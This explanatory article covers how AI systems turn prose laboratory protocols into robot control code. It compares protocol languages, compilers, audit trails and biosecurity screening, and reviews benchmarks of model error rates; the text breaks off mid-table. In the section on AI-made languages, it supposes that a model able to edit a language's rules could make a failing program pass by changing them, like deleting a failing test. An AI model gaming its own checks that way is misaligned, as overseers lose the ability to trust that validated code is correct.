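# Risks When AI Writes the Control Languages for Automated Laboratories

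## How a written request becomes a running experiment

In an automated laboratory, machines carry out most of the physical steps of an experiment under software control. Robots move liquids between small containers, incubators hold samples at a set temperature, and optical readers measure the results. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose users specify and run experiments remotely through software. The work begins with a protocol, the ordered instructions for an experiment, in prose or in machine-readable form. Scientists usually write protocols in prose for other scientists, so they must be translated into instructions a robot can follow. Researchers have mostly done this translation themselves, but AI systems, chiefly large language models (programs that learn from huge bodies of text to produce text and code), now do part of it.

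### One instruction, from sentence to robot

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces such a translation for a harmless instruction to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well. Wells are small cups in a plastic plate, which typically has 96 in eight rows of twelve. A hundred microlitres is a tenth of a millilitre, roughly two drops. In the example, 17 wells have something in them.

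A person at the bench would read the sentence, look at the plate and start pipetting. Software can't look at the plate, so it has to get the number 17, which isn't in the sentence, from an earlier step or from a record of what the plate holds. The sentence also doesn't say where the dye is, whether each well needs a fresh pipette tip, or whether to mix afterwards. Most people would decide these things without noticing.

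Li and colleagues' software, which relies on a language model, first checks the prose protocol for defects, such as a missing step or an inconsistent quantity, and tries to repair them. It then converts the repaired prose into an intermediate representation, a structured form between the prose protocol and the final machine program that isn't tied to any particular device. The entry for the dye instruction lists the type of operation, the exact protocol text behind it, the materials, the volume, and any operations that must finish first. At this stage the instruction is still one operation, with 17 targets. A fixed set of rules then expands it into 17 separate transfers, each with one source, one destination, and a volume split into a number (100) and a unit (µL). The rules involve no interpretation, so the same entry always produces the same transfers. If the list has only 16 transfers,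 the error probably occurred when the software interpreted the prose.

The 17 transfers don't yet refer to real wells. A destination such as "target-01" is a label for a sample that could sit anywhere. The software next groups related actions and looks for a device that can perform the whole group. For the dye, this would be a liquid-handling robot, which moves pipettes over a flat deck to draw up and dispense measured volumes. The software then assigns each label a physical place on the chosen robot. The plate might go in one deck slot, the dye in a reservoir in another, and target-01 in the well at row A, column 1. Only after this step does the software write control code, the device-specific program that moves an instrument. For each transfer, the code makes the robot pick up a tip, move to the reservoir, draw up 100 µL, move to the well and dispense. The robot does this 17 times and uses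 1.7 millilitres of dye, so a reservoir with only 1.5 millilitres would have none left for the sixteenth well.

A compiler is software that translates a protocol into a lower-level form and can reject invalid input. Many compilers work from a protocol language, a formal notation that software can parse, check and translate into machine commands. Examples designed by people include XDL, for chemical synthesis, and LabOP, for biology. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* reports the operators' argument that unambiguous code reduces human error and makes experiments easier to reproduce.

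Formal instructions can also be checked automatically. A schema check tests whether an instruction file has the required fields and allowed values, so it would stop a dye transfer with no volume or with a volume of minus 100. A simulation runs the control code in software, without moving liquids or samples. It can reveal, for instance, that the program sends the pipette to a slot with no plate in it. Eight of the 45 devices that Li and colleagues connected to their system, including centrifuges and plate sealers, have no simulator, so the software can only compare each command with a list of permitted commands and ranges.

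Control code that passes these checks is executable, meaning that it meets the target device's constraints and passes the device's simulator, where one exists. Whether the code carries out the intended experiment is a separate property, called fidelity. Suppose a colleague fills an eighteenth well after the software has counted the occupied ones. The 17 transfers still have every required field, the robot can reach every position, and the simulation finishes without errors, but the eighteenth well gets no dye. No check of the code alone could find this fault.

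### What happens at a cloud laboratory

In a cloud laboratory, the same chain runs between a customer and a company, or between a researcher and a shared university facility. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) divides the process into stages, starting with contracting and preparation. The user creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. Some users ship their own samples, and others rely on the provider's stock. Emerald Cloud Lab's page for prospective customers, *See How It Works*, gives the first step as shipping samples and designing experiments in the company's application.

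Customers of automated laboratories can increasingly request experiments in ordinary language. In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* described customers of the Californian start-up Transcriptic adapting scripted protocols, each step of which became machine-readable code. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, now lets scientists submit a protocol in human language to an AI agent, which replies with a price and an assessment of whether the company's machines can run it. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's website also offers a tool for assembling custom protocols from ready-made modules, and an interface for software agents. However, *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Tessa Alexanian's remark that getting started looks more like "establish a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order.

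The laboratory then runs the experiment as the user has encoded it. Many providers show data in near-real time, and Brockmann and colleagues note that the user can often adjust the experiment or send further instructions during the run. However, D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab told a US workshop that users must plan every step ahead of time and cannot tinker during the run, and called this a major limit on adoption, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024). The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since sending a new instruction differs from improvising at the bench, where a scientist might notice an odd colour and try another reagent. At the end the user downloads the data, and in some cases the provider ships physical products back.

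People remain in the building throughout. Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time* describes Emerald's staff conducting the experiments in a highly automated facility, and Kleinbaum also spoke of technicians working alongside the robots. Laboratories that advertise their AI rely on people too. In AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents turn natural-language requests into molecular biology experiments. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people configured that laboratory, prepared its reagents, restocked its supplies, helped it recover from a few equipment failures and interpreted some of its results.

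Some of the work left to people requires knowledge more than labour. Brockmann and colleagues write that users still need laboratory experience to set an experiment's objectives and foresee where it may fail, and that remote access cannot replace watching in person, which catches mistakes earlier. The system that Li and colleagues describe turns any step that no available device can perform into a written instruction for a person and keeps the step's place in the sequence. If the laboratory had no liquid-handling robot, a person would add the blue dye to the wells by hand.

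### Three places for AI in the chain

An AI system can draft the prose protocol, choosing the materials, quantities and order of steps, which would otherwise be the scientist's job. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI and Ginkgo, a language model went further and designed successive rounds of experiments, which a cloud laboratory carried out. Mistakes at this level are scientific ones, such as choosing the wrong reagent or leaving out a step.

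An AI system can also write code in a language that people designed. AutoLabs, announced in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), translates experimental goals into the language of a specific robot. The translation can be wrong even when the experiment is sound, such as when a volume in millilitres reaches the robot as the same number of microlitres. Many recent systems both draft the protocol and write the code. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers both writing the protocol and running it.

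Finally, the AI could devise the format or the language itself. The intermediate representation in the dye example has 26 actions, including liquid transfer, incubation and plate reading. If a model needed to photograph the plate and added a twenty-seventh action with its own list of required fields, it would change what counts as a valid instruction. When people define the language beforehand, checking the model's code against its rules may catch a mistake. A model that writes both the rules and the code could leave the same thing out of each, and the check would pass.

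Most of the available evidence concerns drafting and coding, so how far it applies to languages that an AI devises is largely inference.

### Errors, records and screening

Code that runs may not carry out the experiment the scientist intended. Li and colleagues warn that compiling a flawed protocol directly can yield valid code for a scientifically invalid experiment. The resulting error is silent if it raises no alarm and leaves plausible but wrong results. If a draft gives 10 µL of dye where the scientist wanted 100 µL, the robot will dispense 10 µL precisely into all 17 wells. Somebody might notice the pale colour if the dye is blue, but probably nobody would notice the same mistake with a clear liquid. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures among the persistent problems of biological experiments, alongside sample mix-ups,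 contamination, drift over time and ambiguity about what a protocol is meant to do. The danger grows when results feed into the next experiment. According to *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) in the United States, small errors in an autonomous laboratory could compound over cycles of designing, building, testing and learning.

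Finding such an error afterwards depends on an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who or what created, changed, approved and ran a protocol. Kleinbaum told the National Academies workshop that documentation is built into an automated laboratory, because it performs experiments exactly to specification. But a perfect log of 17 dispenses does not show whether the scientist, a model that drafted the prose, a model that "corrected" it, or a conversion rule set the volume at 100 µL. Li and colleagues deal with part of this by linking each transfer to the words it came from, and by recording every repair to the original protocol with the evidence for it. An investigator would also want to know which person approved the run, so Turner asks for good records of who authorised the work.

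Screening for misuse takes several forms. Customer screening checks who a customer is and whether the stated use is legitimate. Sequence screening compares ordered DNA or RNA with known sequences of concern before it is made. Protocol screening, the least settled of these practices, reviews a whole proposed experiment for biological risk before it runs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out in 2019 that a cloud laboratory did not necessarily know what experiments its customers were running, and called for screening of experiments as well as customers. Practice varies, and Kleinbaum said that Emerald vets both. AI translation matters for screening because each step from prose to machine commands removes context. A list of transfers gives sources, destinations and volumes, but very little about purpose. To judge purpose, reviewers need the prose and the stated aim, and if an AI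 wrote those too, they also need to know what the person asked it for.

The checks described earlier stop bad code by testing for operational safety, meaning whether a run will work without damage. They don't test for biosecurity, meaning whether the experiment should be run at all. James Zou makes this distinction in a commentary on AutoDNA that Turner quotes: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before execution, which might catch, in Turner's example, an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. A legitimate experiment can fail that test, and one that no laboratory should run can pass it, since the simulator has no information about what the liquids are for.

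Some cases don't fit neatly under either safety or security. EBRC reserves "security" for deliberate misuse and treats honest mistakes under safety, but notes that well-intentioned researchers could make mistakes that cause significant harm. Neither a simulator nor a check on the customer's good faith would necessarily catch such a mistake, so someone with the right knowledge has to review the experiment itself. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, accepts that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that require a person's explicit authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

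## Protocol languages: what they state and what they leave out

A list of 17 dye transfers doesn't include the reason for making the wells blue, who requested them or which bottle of dye to use. Whether a user records these facts with the instructions depends partly on whether the protocol language has fields for them. The published specifications of these languages are therefore evidence of what a laboratory could record about an experiment and which mistakes its software could catch before a robot moves.

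*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that many published prose protocols are incomplete or ambiguous. Bota Biosciences (2026), a biomanufacturing company, gives the example of "resuspend in an appropriate volume", which leaves the reader to guess the amount. People have tried to fix this with programming languages for well over a decade. *Biocoder* (2010) presented a language that its two designers believed was the first to express realistic molecular biology protocols without being closely tied to one platform. They wrote more than 65 protocols in it, and a person then carried out an experiment using one of these programs as the reference. The designers made sure that programs could be printed as readable text, since someone at a bench might be reading them. Most later languages are meant for machines as well as people.

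### Seven formats

The start-up Transcriptic created Autoprotocol for its cloud laboratory. The reference for the open-source Python library (Autoprotocol, 2021) defines a protocol as a sequence of instructions and the set of containers they act on, with optional time constraints. The instructions are written in JSON, a plain-text format made of labelled fields. In the introductory example, a few lines of Python produce two instructions, the first to seal a plate with foil at 165 °C for 1.5 seconds and the second to spin it in a centrifuge for one minute at 1,000 times the force of gravity. Each instruction has fields for the operation (such as "seal"), the object it acts on and the settings.

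XDL, the chemical description language, comes from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, which has published it as an open standard. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, describes its programs as abstract commands such as Add, Stir and Filter, applied to reagents and vessels. A typical line looks like `<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="blue dye" volume="10 mL" />`. The line doesn't specify which pump or valve to use. A compiler called the Chempiler determines that from a description of the laboratory's equipment, so a laboratory with different pumps can use the same file.

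LabOP, the Laboratory Open Protocol language, is a free and open format for biology. Its maintainers, a group called Bioprotocols, built it partly on Autoprotocol and Aquarium. *PRISM* (2026), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, describes Aquarium as combining a protocol language with inventory tracking and oversight of technicians. A LabOP program is a network of linked items. A transfer, for instance, links to its source, destination and amount, each of which can link to further information. The same format can hold the record of a run and the resulting data. Bioprotocols' public code repository, *Laboratory Open Protocol (LabOP) Language*, lists ten contributors and explains how to submit runs to Strateos, Transcriptic's successor.

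Emerald Cloud Lab's Symbolic Lab Language extends the Wolfram Language, a commercial general-purpose programming language. Users call a function for the type of experiment they want and set its options. The dye step would look something like `ExperimentTransfer[dye, well, 100 Microliter]`. If a user leaves an option blank, Emerald's software chooses a value.

Opentrons, which makes relatively cheap liquid-handling robots, began with a format close to Autoprotocol. In an early draft, written around 2015, the company simplified Transcriptic's format to suit its own robot and hoped that users would test protocols locally and then scale them up in "the cloud". Its main interface is now an open-source Python library. A program is ordinary Python with a `run` function and lines such as `pipette.transfer(100, reservoir["A1"], plate["A1"])`. Language models already write this code for customers through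 an Opentrons chat tool, which turns a request in everyday language into a program and simulates it in the same window.

SiLA 2, by contrast, is a free communication standard for laboratory devices. A non-profit consortium of instrument makers, software companies and users maintains it. A manufacturer describes a device's commands in a standard file, and any compatible software can then call them. The standard doesn't describe experiments. A plate sealer might offer a "seal" command with a temperature and a duration, but some other program has to decide that sealing comes after filling.

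The newest of the seven is the Biology Protocol Language (BPL), which Bota Biosciences released in June 2026 under the open-source MIT licence. *Towards autonomous biology* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains its main rules: every quantity has a physical unit, every reagent has a declared physical form, and the compiler tracks the state of every container. A dye step in BPL would have to declare that the dye is a liquid and give its volume as 100 µL, because 100 without a unit would fail.

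Song and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to translate prose into BPL. The model uses the compiler's error messages to revise its program until no errors remain. The paper's abstract reports an overall score of 95.1 for fidelity to the source text on 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*, but Bota's announcement gives 95.1% as the first-pass result and 98.6% after two rounds of feedback. Both figures measure agreement with the published protocol, so a program would not lose points for copying a mistake from it.

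### What a program has room for

The table compares what a user can state in each format. An entry such as "none" means the program has no standard place for the information, though the laboratory may keep it in other software.

| Format | Maintainer and access | Purpose | Materials | Author and approver | Version | Mistakes the software can reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoprotocol | Autoprotocol Development Team; open | Free-text description in a separate manifest file | Container type and inventory number | None | In the manifest | Malformed instructions; operations a container can't take |
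| Symbolic Lab Language | Emerald Cloud Lab; the company's own | Notes beside the program | Links to the company's sample and stock records | Submitting account; no approver in the program | None in the program | Conflicting options; settings an instrument can't reach |
| XDL | Cronin group, Glasgow; open | None in the core sections | Named reagents and vessels; origin not required | None in the core sections | None in the core sections | Unknown commands; equipment the laboratory lacks |
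| LabOP | Bioprotocols; open | Free-text description | Linked identifiers, which can lead to outside records | Links can name people; approver not required | Links to earlier versions | Missing inputs; inputs of the wrong type |
| Opentrons Python interface | Opentrons; open | Optional description | Equipment by catalogue name; optional names for liquids | Optional author; no approver | Interface version required; protocol version not | In simulation: missing tips, occupied deck slots |
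| SiLA 2 | SiLA consortium; open | None | Only where a device's command includes them | Originator of the device description; no approver | Version of the device description | Values outside the declared type or range |
| BPL | Bota Biosciences; open | Not among the announced features | Physical form of each reagent; origin not among the announced features | Not among the announced features | Not among the announced features | Wrong units; physically impossible operations |

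The formats in the table cover approval least. LabOP's links could express that a named person approved a protocol, but none of the formats requires an approver's name before the program can run. This is reasonable because approval normally happens in the ordering system around the language, where accounts and permissions already exist, and a scientist sharing a method with a colleague abroad doesn't need a local safety officer's signature. The drawback is that when somebody copies the file to another laboratory, the approval remains in the original ordering system.

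Materials are better covered, although an identifier is often useful only to the laboratory that issued it. In a sample Autoprotocol program, the user refers to a 96-well plate by an inventory number and moves 50 µL from well A1 to well B4. Only someone with access to the provider's inventory can look up what A1 holds. XDL's reagent names are easier to read, but a name like "blue dye" doesn't identify the supplier or batch number, and two bottles with the same name may differ.

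Missing settings are harder to notice than missing names. According to a comment in Autoprotocol's seal-and-spin example, "some parameters are explicitly specified and others are left to vendor defaults". That comment appears in the Python program but not in the JSON it generates, which lists only the explicit settings. Two providers with different defaults could therefore run the same file differently, and comparing their files would not reveal the difference. Emerald's automatic options raise the same issue unless the laboratory saves the values its software set.

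Most of these formats have no good place to state a protocol's purpose, since a machine doesn't need it, but a system can store the purpose alongside the protocol. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes an AI system that writes and adapts biological protocols and keeps the user's original query with the request, along with constraints such as the species. The system extracts operations and timings from published methods together with supporting quotations, and a program checks that each quotation occurs in the source. A person reviews the protocol before laboratory use and can at least compare it with what the user asked for. No format can ensure that the stated request is complete or true.

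### What a compiler can reject

A compiler can reject a program only for breaking its rules. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) describes three kinds of rules for a small language that expresses questions about images. The grammar determines which strings of text count as programs. The metamodel defines the kinds of object in a program and how they may connect. Designers add separate constraints, 17 in this language, for rules that fit into neither. One of them forbids circular dependencies, such as two steps that each need the other's result, which can make a grammatical program impossible to run.

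Laboratory languages differ mostly in how much they specify beyond grammar. For example, the early Opentrons draft had all volumes in microlitres, so a user who typed 1 and meant a millilitre would have got a thousandth of the intended amount without a warning. Autoprotocol writes the unit next to the number, as in "50:microliter". BPL requires units and checks that they suit the operation, so a volume in seconds would fail.

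PRISM criticizes earlier protocol descriptions for giving little help with checking physical feasibility before a run. BPL addresses this problem by tracking containers. A schema check would miss that the reservoir in the earlier example holds too little dye, because each transfer is valid on its own. A compiler that subtracts 100 µL from the reservoir after each transfer would find the shortage. Computer scientists have taken this idea further on microfluidic chips, which move tiny droplets through channels. One research compiler rejects programs that use up the same fluid twice or would bring together chemicals from incompatible hazard groups.

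Compilers can therefore catch some chemical hazards as well as syntax errors, provided that someone has written a rule for the hazard and the program identifies its materials accurately. These checks don't catch mistakes that are physically reasonable, such as the earlier example of 10 µL of dye instead of 100 µL.

### Fixed vocabularies and general-purpose code

A declarative format describes the operations and their settings, and other software works out how to perform them. Autoprotocol's JSON and XDL's basic command lists are declarative. The Opentrons interface uses a general-purpose language, as many laboratories do. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* calls Python scripts the de facto protocol language.

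Restricted protocol languages are easier to inspect than Python because the reader knows in advance everything that can appear. If a protocol is a plain list of transfers, a short script can count them, add up the dye and confirm that nothing leaves the plate. A Python program can calculate its volumes from a file, fetch instructions from another computer, or base its next step on a measurement. No checking program can predict what every possible Python program will do. Simulation helps by listing the commands the robot would perform, but the list covers only the path the simulation took. Suppose a program measures the colour of each well and adds more dye if the well is too pale. A simulator has no real plate to measure, so it has to use made-up readings. If those readings are dark enough, the command to add more dye never appears in the reviewer's list.

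Many experiments, however, need that kind of decision. A chemist may want to stir until a solid dissolves, and a plain list of commands cannot express "until". XDL's developers ran into this limit. *LabBuilder* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing virtual laboratories, cites a 2024 extension that gave XDL logical control flow, so that a program can repeat steps or choose between them. The extension made the language more useful but also made its programs harder to check by reading from top to bottom.

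A user whose instrument has an unusual function must either wait for the maintainers to add a command or write custom code outside the language, where its checks don't apply. PRISM describes existing protocol descriptions as static, tied to specific configurations, and reliant on specialised expertise to develop. Song and colleagues think that earlier formalisms traded "expressiveness for rigor, portability for standardization, or usability for provenance". They designed BPL to avoid those trade-offs, but their physical tests covered only two kinds of work: building a library of fluorescent-protein constructs and moving a chemical separation method from one type of instrument to another.

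*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a declarative stack for laboratories run by AI agents. It also points out that discoveries can happen while a scientist is operating an instrument, when an unexpected clue prompts a change of course. These ideas are in tension, but a laboratory can combine them by having the agent stop, write a new declarative file and submit it for the same checks as the original. This keeps every change open to inspection, but it slows the work, and a reviewer's approval of the first file doesn't extend to later ones.

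A common compromise is to write in one kind of language and submit the other. Autoprotocol users write Python, with loops and calculations, and the library converts the result into a declarative list before anything reaches the laboratory. The reviewer gets a complete list of the planned operations but not the explanation for them. For example, a loop with the comment "every occupied well" might become 17 transfers, without any note that these were the occupied wells.

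### When AI makes the language

Designing a protocol language by hand takes years, and each new field needs its own vocabulary. *ChatGPT Prompt Patterns for Improving Code Quality* (2023), a catalogue of prompting techniques for software engineers, describes an early shortcut in which a language model creates its own domain-specific language (DSL), a language for one field or task. The model explains the language to the user and generates examples, which the user can store and show to the model later. The language was meant to be compact, because models can read only a limited amount of text at once.

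AutoDSL, which Yu-Zhe Shi and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early attempt to derive laboratory languages automatically. It takes a collection of written protocols from one field and works out a language to fit them. It determines the syntax by searching for program structures, such as repetition and conditions, that match how the protocols are organised. To determine meaning, it groups similar operations across the collection and infers what each one requires, such as a temperature and a duration for an incubation.

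Shi and colleagues derived languages for five fields and compared them with BioCoder, a hand-made language. They concluded that the derived languages could help language models plan and carry out procedures. Their tests covered protocol texts and model-written plans, so they don't show how well a derived language would work on a robot. The method can also carry omissions from published protocols into the language itself. If most protocols in a field never mention how fast to stir, the derived language may have no way to specify stirring speed, and even a careful author using it would be unable to add that detail.

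Shi's group later worked on translating written protocols into machine-readable structured forms. Two years after AutoDSL appeared, Cao and colleagues cited it alongside XDL as earlier work on structuring chemical procedures. Their own system generates laboratory layouts, and other recent teams have likewise used AI to write programs within formats that researchers define. BPL and the intermediate representation of Li and colleagues, which has a fixed list of actions, both work this way. Published accounts of laboratories that routinely run on an AI-derived language are hard to find, so the consequences for reviewers have to be inferred, partly from what already happens with new formats that people design.

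An unfamiliar format can be hard to read even when every word in it is English. A harmless example comes from biocompute, a small project with its own Python-based format. The program fills each of three wells with 80 of red dye, 40 of green and 20 of blue, then mixes and photographs them. It gives no units, so the reader has to find those elsewhere. "Fill" is also ambiguous, since it could mean adding an amount or topping the well up to a level. Here it must mean adding, because a well that already holds 80 can't be topped up to 40, so each well ends with 140. If the program listed blue first and red last, the well could end with either 140 or 80, depending on what "fill" meant. People who use a language every day know what its words mean, but the first outside reviewer of a language that a model devised last week has only the model's description and examples.

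If the language is private, a reviewer outside the laboratory may have the program but not the compiler or the definitions, and so has to rely on the operator's explanation. Tools built for other formats, including any that screen whole experiments, won't work on the program. The laboratory's own staff may not do much better if only the model that made the language can read it easily. They could ask the model to translate the program back into prose, but the model could misinterpret the language in the same way when writing the program and when translating it, and the prose would look correct.

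Of these conditions, change is the most awkward for anyone investigating an old run. If "mix" meant three pipette strokes in Monday's version of the language and ten in Friday's, an investigator would need to know which version a program used. Opentrons handles this by requiring each program to state the version of the interface it was written for. People release these versions occasionally and publish notes on what changed. But an AI system could revise its format between experiments, and the laboratory would then have to save the whole language definition with every run.

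Frequent change weakens automatic checks as well. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* describes a technique that steers a language model as it writes, so that the program obeys the grammar, the metamodel and the extra constraints. The technique needs those rules beforehand. If the model can also edit the rules, it can make an invalid program valid by changing them, even without bad intent, as a programmer in a hurry might delete a failing test. A person could approve each change to the rules, which would be much less work than approving each program if the rules rarely changed.

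### Whether a common format would help

Much of this trouble would ease if every language had to be translated into one public intermediate representation before reaching a machine. Reviewers could then learn the public language and ignore the private ones. Li and colleagues argue that a standard interface between experimental descriptions and laboratory actions would let others reproduce and audit the translation. Compilers offer a precedent for this design, which also reduces the number of translators needed. Li and colleagues connected 45 devices. Linking ten languages directly to that many devices would take 450 translators. With a shared representation, each language and each device needs only one, for a total of 55. Any check written for the shared representation would also cover all ten languages.

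This is the strongest reason to think AI-made languages need not make review worse. It could even improve on current practice, in which reviewers read a mixture of prose, Python and company formats. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a similar chain, from an abstract design through a formal protocol to device commands, ending in a machine-readable record of what happened. A reviewer could use that record to compare the planned transfers with the real ones.

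The field's history is less encouraging. Autoprotocol was meant to work across different automation systems, but Opentrons modified it to fit one robot. LabOP then set out to bridge the existing formats. In August 2026, *ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues) reported that studies still lacked an intermediate representation connecting protocol parsing with robotic execution, and introduced one. A paper by Li and colleagues, which shares three authors with *ProtoAct*, introduced another. Each team had reasons for its choices, since a robot arm needs different details from a pipetting machine. A shared format that covers both must either include every detail, which makes it hard to read, or leave some to device-specific extensions, which are themselves smaller private formats.

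A common format would also shift some of the risk to the translator and the shared rules. Reviewers would depend on the translator from the private language into the public one, and if it drops a step, they will see a protocol that looks correct but is missing that step. Generating the machine's commands only from the reviewed version would partly address this, because the robot could then perform only what the reviewer read, but the experiment would still lack the dropped step. A flaw in the shared rules would affect every laboratory that uses them at once, although more people would be looking for it.

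A common set of machine actions would not show what an experiment is for. To be useful for screening, a public format would need a compulsory header stating the aim, the author, the approver and the origin of the materials. Adding this header is technically easy, but getting companies and universities to agree on its contents, and to accept that strangers may read it, is harder.

A specification shows what users can record, but real files may contain far less or far more detail. Even a compulsory field guarantees only that something has been entered. In the sample manifest that Autoprotocol gives its users, the description is "This is a protocol", and it appears alongside a name, a version number and a licence.

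## Tests of how often AI-written protocols are wrong

A protocol with every field filled in can still give the wrong volume. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, to measure how often language models make such errors. Some laboratory benchmarks test how a model handles prose protocols, and others test the control code it writes. In most of the prose tests, researchers plant an error in a sound protocol and see whether the model notices. These tests are easier to mark than protocols written from scratch, but they measure how well a model catches mistakes rather than how many it makes.

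### From single scripts to question sets

In 2023, when it was still news that a language model could write robot code, Takashi Inagaki and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, short goals in everyday language. It wrote scripts for an Opentrons robot without anyone specifying the robot's movements. *BioPlanner* (2023) tested models' planning. It took biology protocols from Protocols.io, a public site with over 9,000 of them, and translated the steps into a limited set of permitted actions so that software could mark a model's plan automatically.

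Researchers now ask models to do much more. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a person gave a later OpenAI model the printed instructions for a DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot's deck. The model had to work out every volume itself. Once its script loaded without errors, the person ran it unedited on the robot.

Scores on the older question sets have also risen. LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology tasks, includes ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols. Li and colleagues, whose LabCompiler software translated the blue-dye instruction earlier, list results on ProtocolQA's 108 public questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 53% right, and people got 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, got 83%, and LabCompiler got 86%. Anthropic had already announced a score of 83% for its Claude model in October 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude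 for Life Sciences*).

A model can use the options in a multiple-choice question to work out roughly where to look. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) removed the options. For its protocol tasks, called ProtocolQA2, experts changed a detail in each protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the result would clearly be ruined. They then described the failure and asked for the single error that explained it. A harmless example would be: "All 17 wells are colourless. What went wrong?" ProtocolQA2 has 125 tasks, some of which require the model to find the error in a PDF. Across all the kinds of task that LABBench2 shares with its predecessor, accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2.

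Edison Scientific, the company behind the *ProtocolQA2* benchmark, ranks Google's Gemini 3 Pro first on its leaderboard with 61.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 58.4%. The benchmark has only 125 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four points and the order of these two models means little. A re-run on a UK government evaluation site, also titled *LABBench2*, scored GPT-5.2 at 44.7%, compared with 41.6% on the company's leaderboard. These runs date from early 2026 or before, and the models are older than the ones Li and colleagues tested.

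Even without answer options, ProtocolQA2 gives the model a large clue, because the question says that the experiment failed and how. A silent error comes with no such description. BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov introduced in 2024, is harder in this respect because the model has to find the change that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes to the same protocol. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 12.5% to 25.0% for four models with downloadable weights, so even the best of them missed three-quarters of the errors. Stronger models would probably do better.

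### Judging a step and writing a whole protocol

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests models on five tasks: answering questions about a protocol, putting shuffled steps in order, spotting errors, writing a protocol, and explaining the reasoning behind an answer. The team turned 26,933 protocols written by people into more than 550,000 practice and test items, then tested ten general-purpose models on about a thousand items per task.

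In the error-spotting task, the model is given one step with its surrounding steps and classifies it as correct or incorrect. About half the steps contain an error, so guessing would score around 50%. The ten models scored between 56% and 65%, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo was usually right when it flagged a step, but it caught only 16% of the faulty steps, so a laboratory relying on it would run many bad protocols. DeepSeek-R1 caught 66% of them, but nearly four in ten of the steps it flagged were correct, so a laboratory would waste time on good protocols. When the models were asked to explain an error, their explanation matched the real error in only 15% to 45% of cases, depending on the model.

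The writing task comes closest to measuring mistakes in protocols that a model drafts. Every model left out more than half of the steps in the published protocol, and most of the steps they did write matched nothing in it. These figures probably overstate the problem in one way, because the scoring software compared each draft with a single published protocol, so a sound alternative method would lose marks. They probably also understate it, because the software matched steps by overall similarity of meaning. A draft could therefore get credit for "add 100 µL of dye" when the published protocol said "add 10 µL of dye".

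Liu and colleagues also built a system that looks up related protocols before it answers. It raised error-spotting accuracy from 65% to 82% and the share of necessary steps in its drafts from 43% to 62%. On the 108 LAB-Bench questions, which came from outside the collection, the lookup added only four points. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on having a closely related protocol to consult, which a laboratory trying something new may not have.

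All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The trade-off between missed errors and false alarms still applies to any checker.

### Two thousand planted errors

Laboratories need errors in protocols to be fixed as well as found, and Li and colleagues tested both. They generated about 4,000 altered versions of validated public protocols, each with one planted error. After automatic checks they kept 2,400, with 600 for each of four kinds of error. They set aside 400 for practice and used the other 2,000 for the test. Five reviewers with doctorates checked a fifth of the test protocols.

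The four kinds are easy to illustrate with a protocol for dissolving blue powder in water, adding 100 µL of the solution to each of 17 wells, shaking the plate and measuring the colour.

- **Wrong value or material:** the protocol says to dissolve the powder in vegetable oil, where a water-soluble dye will just sink.
- **Missing step:** the instruction to dissolve the powder has gone, but a later step still uses the solution.
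- **Contradiction between steps:** the protocol fills 17 wells and then measures 24.
- **Vague instruction:** "add 100 µL" has become "add an appropriate amount".

Each system had to name the kind of error and correct the protocol. The named error was either right or wrong, and a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Two language models scored the corrected protocol, giving two points for a full fix, one for a partial fix with a minor flaw, and none if the error remained or the correction introduced a serious new one. Li and colleagues converted the average score to a scale of 0 to 100.

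The test compared LabCompiler with seven language models and with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the seven models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of errors named correctly, followed by the repair score.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | LabCompiler without memory | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
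| Wrong value or material | 79.4 / 61.2 | 76.8 / 59.8 | 78.8 / 54.0 | 85.6 / 63.9 |
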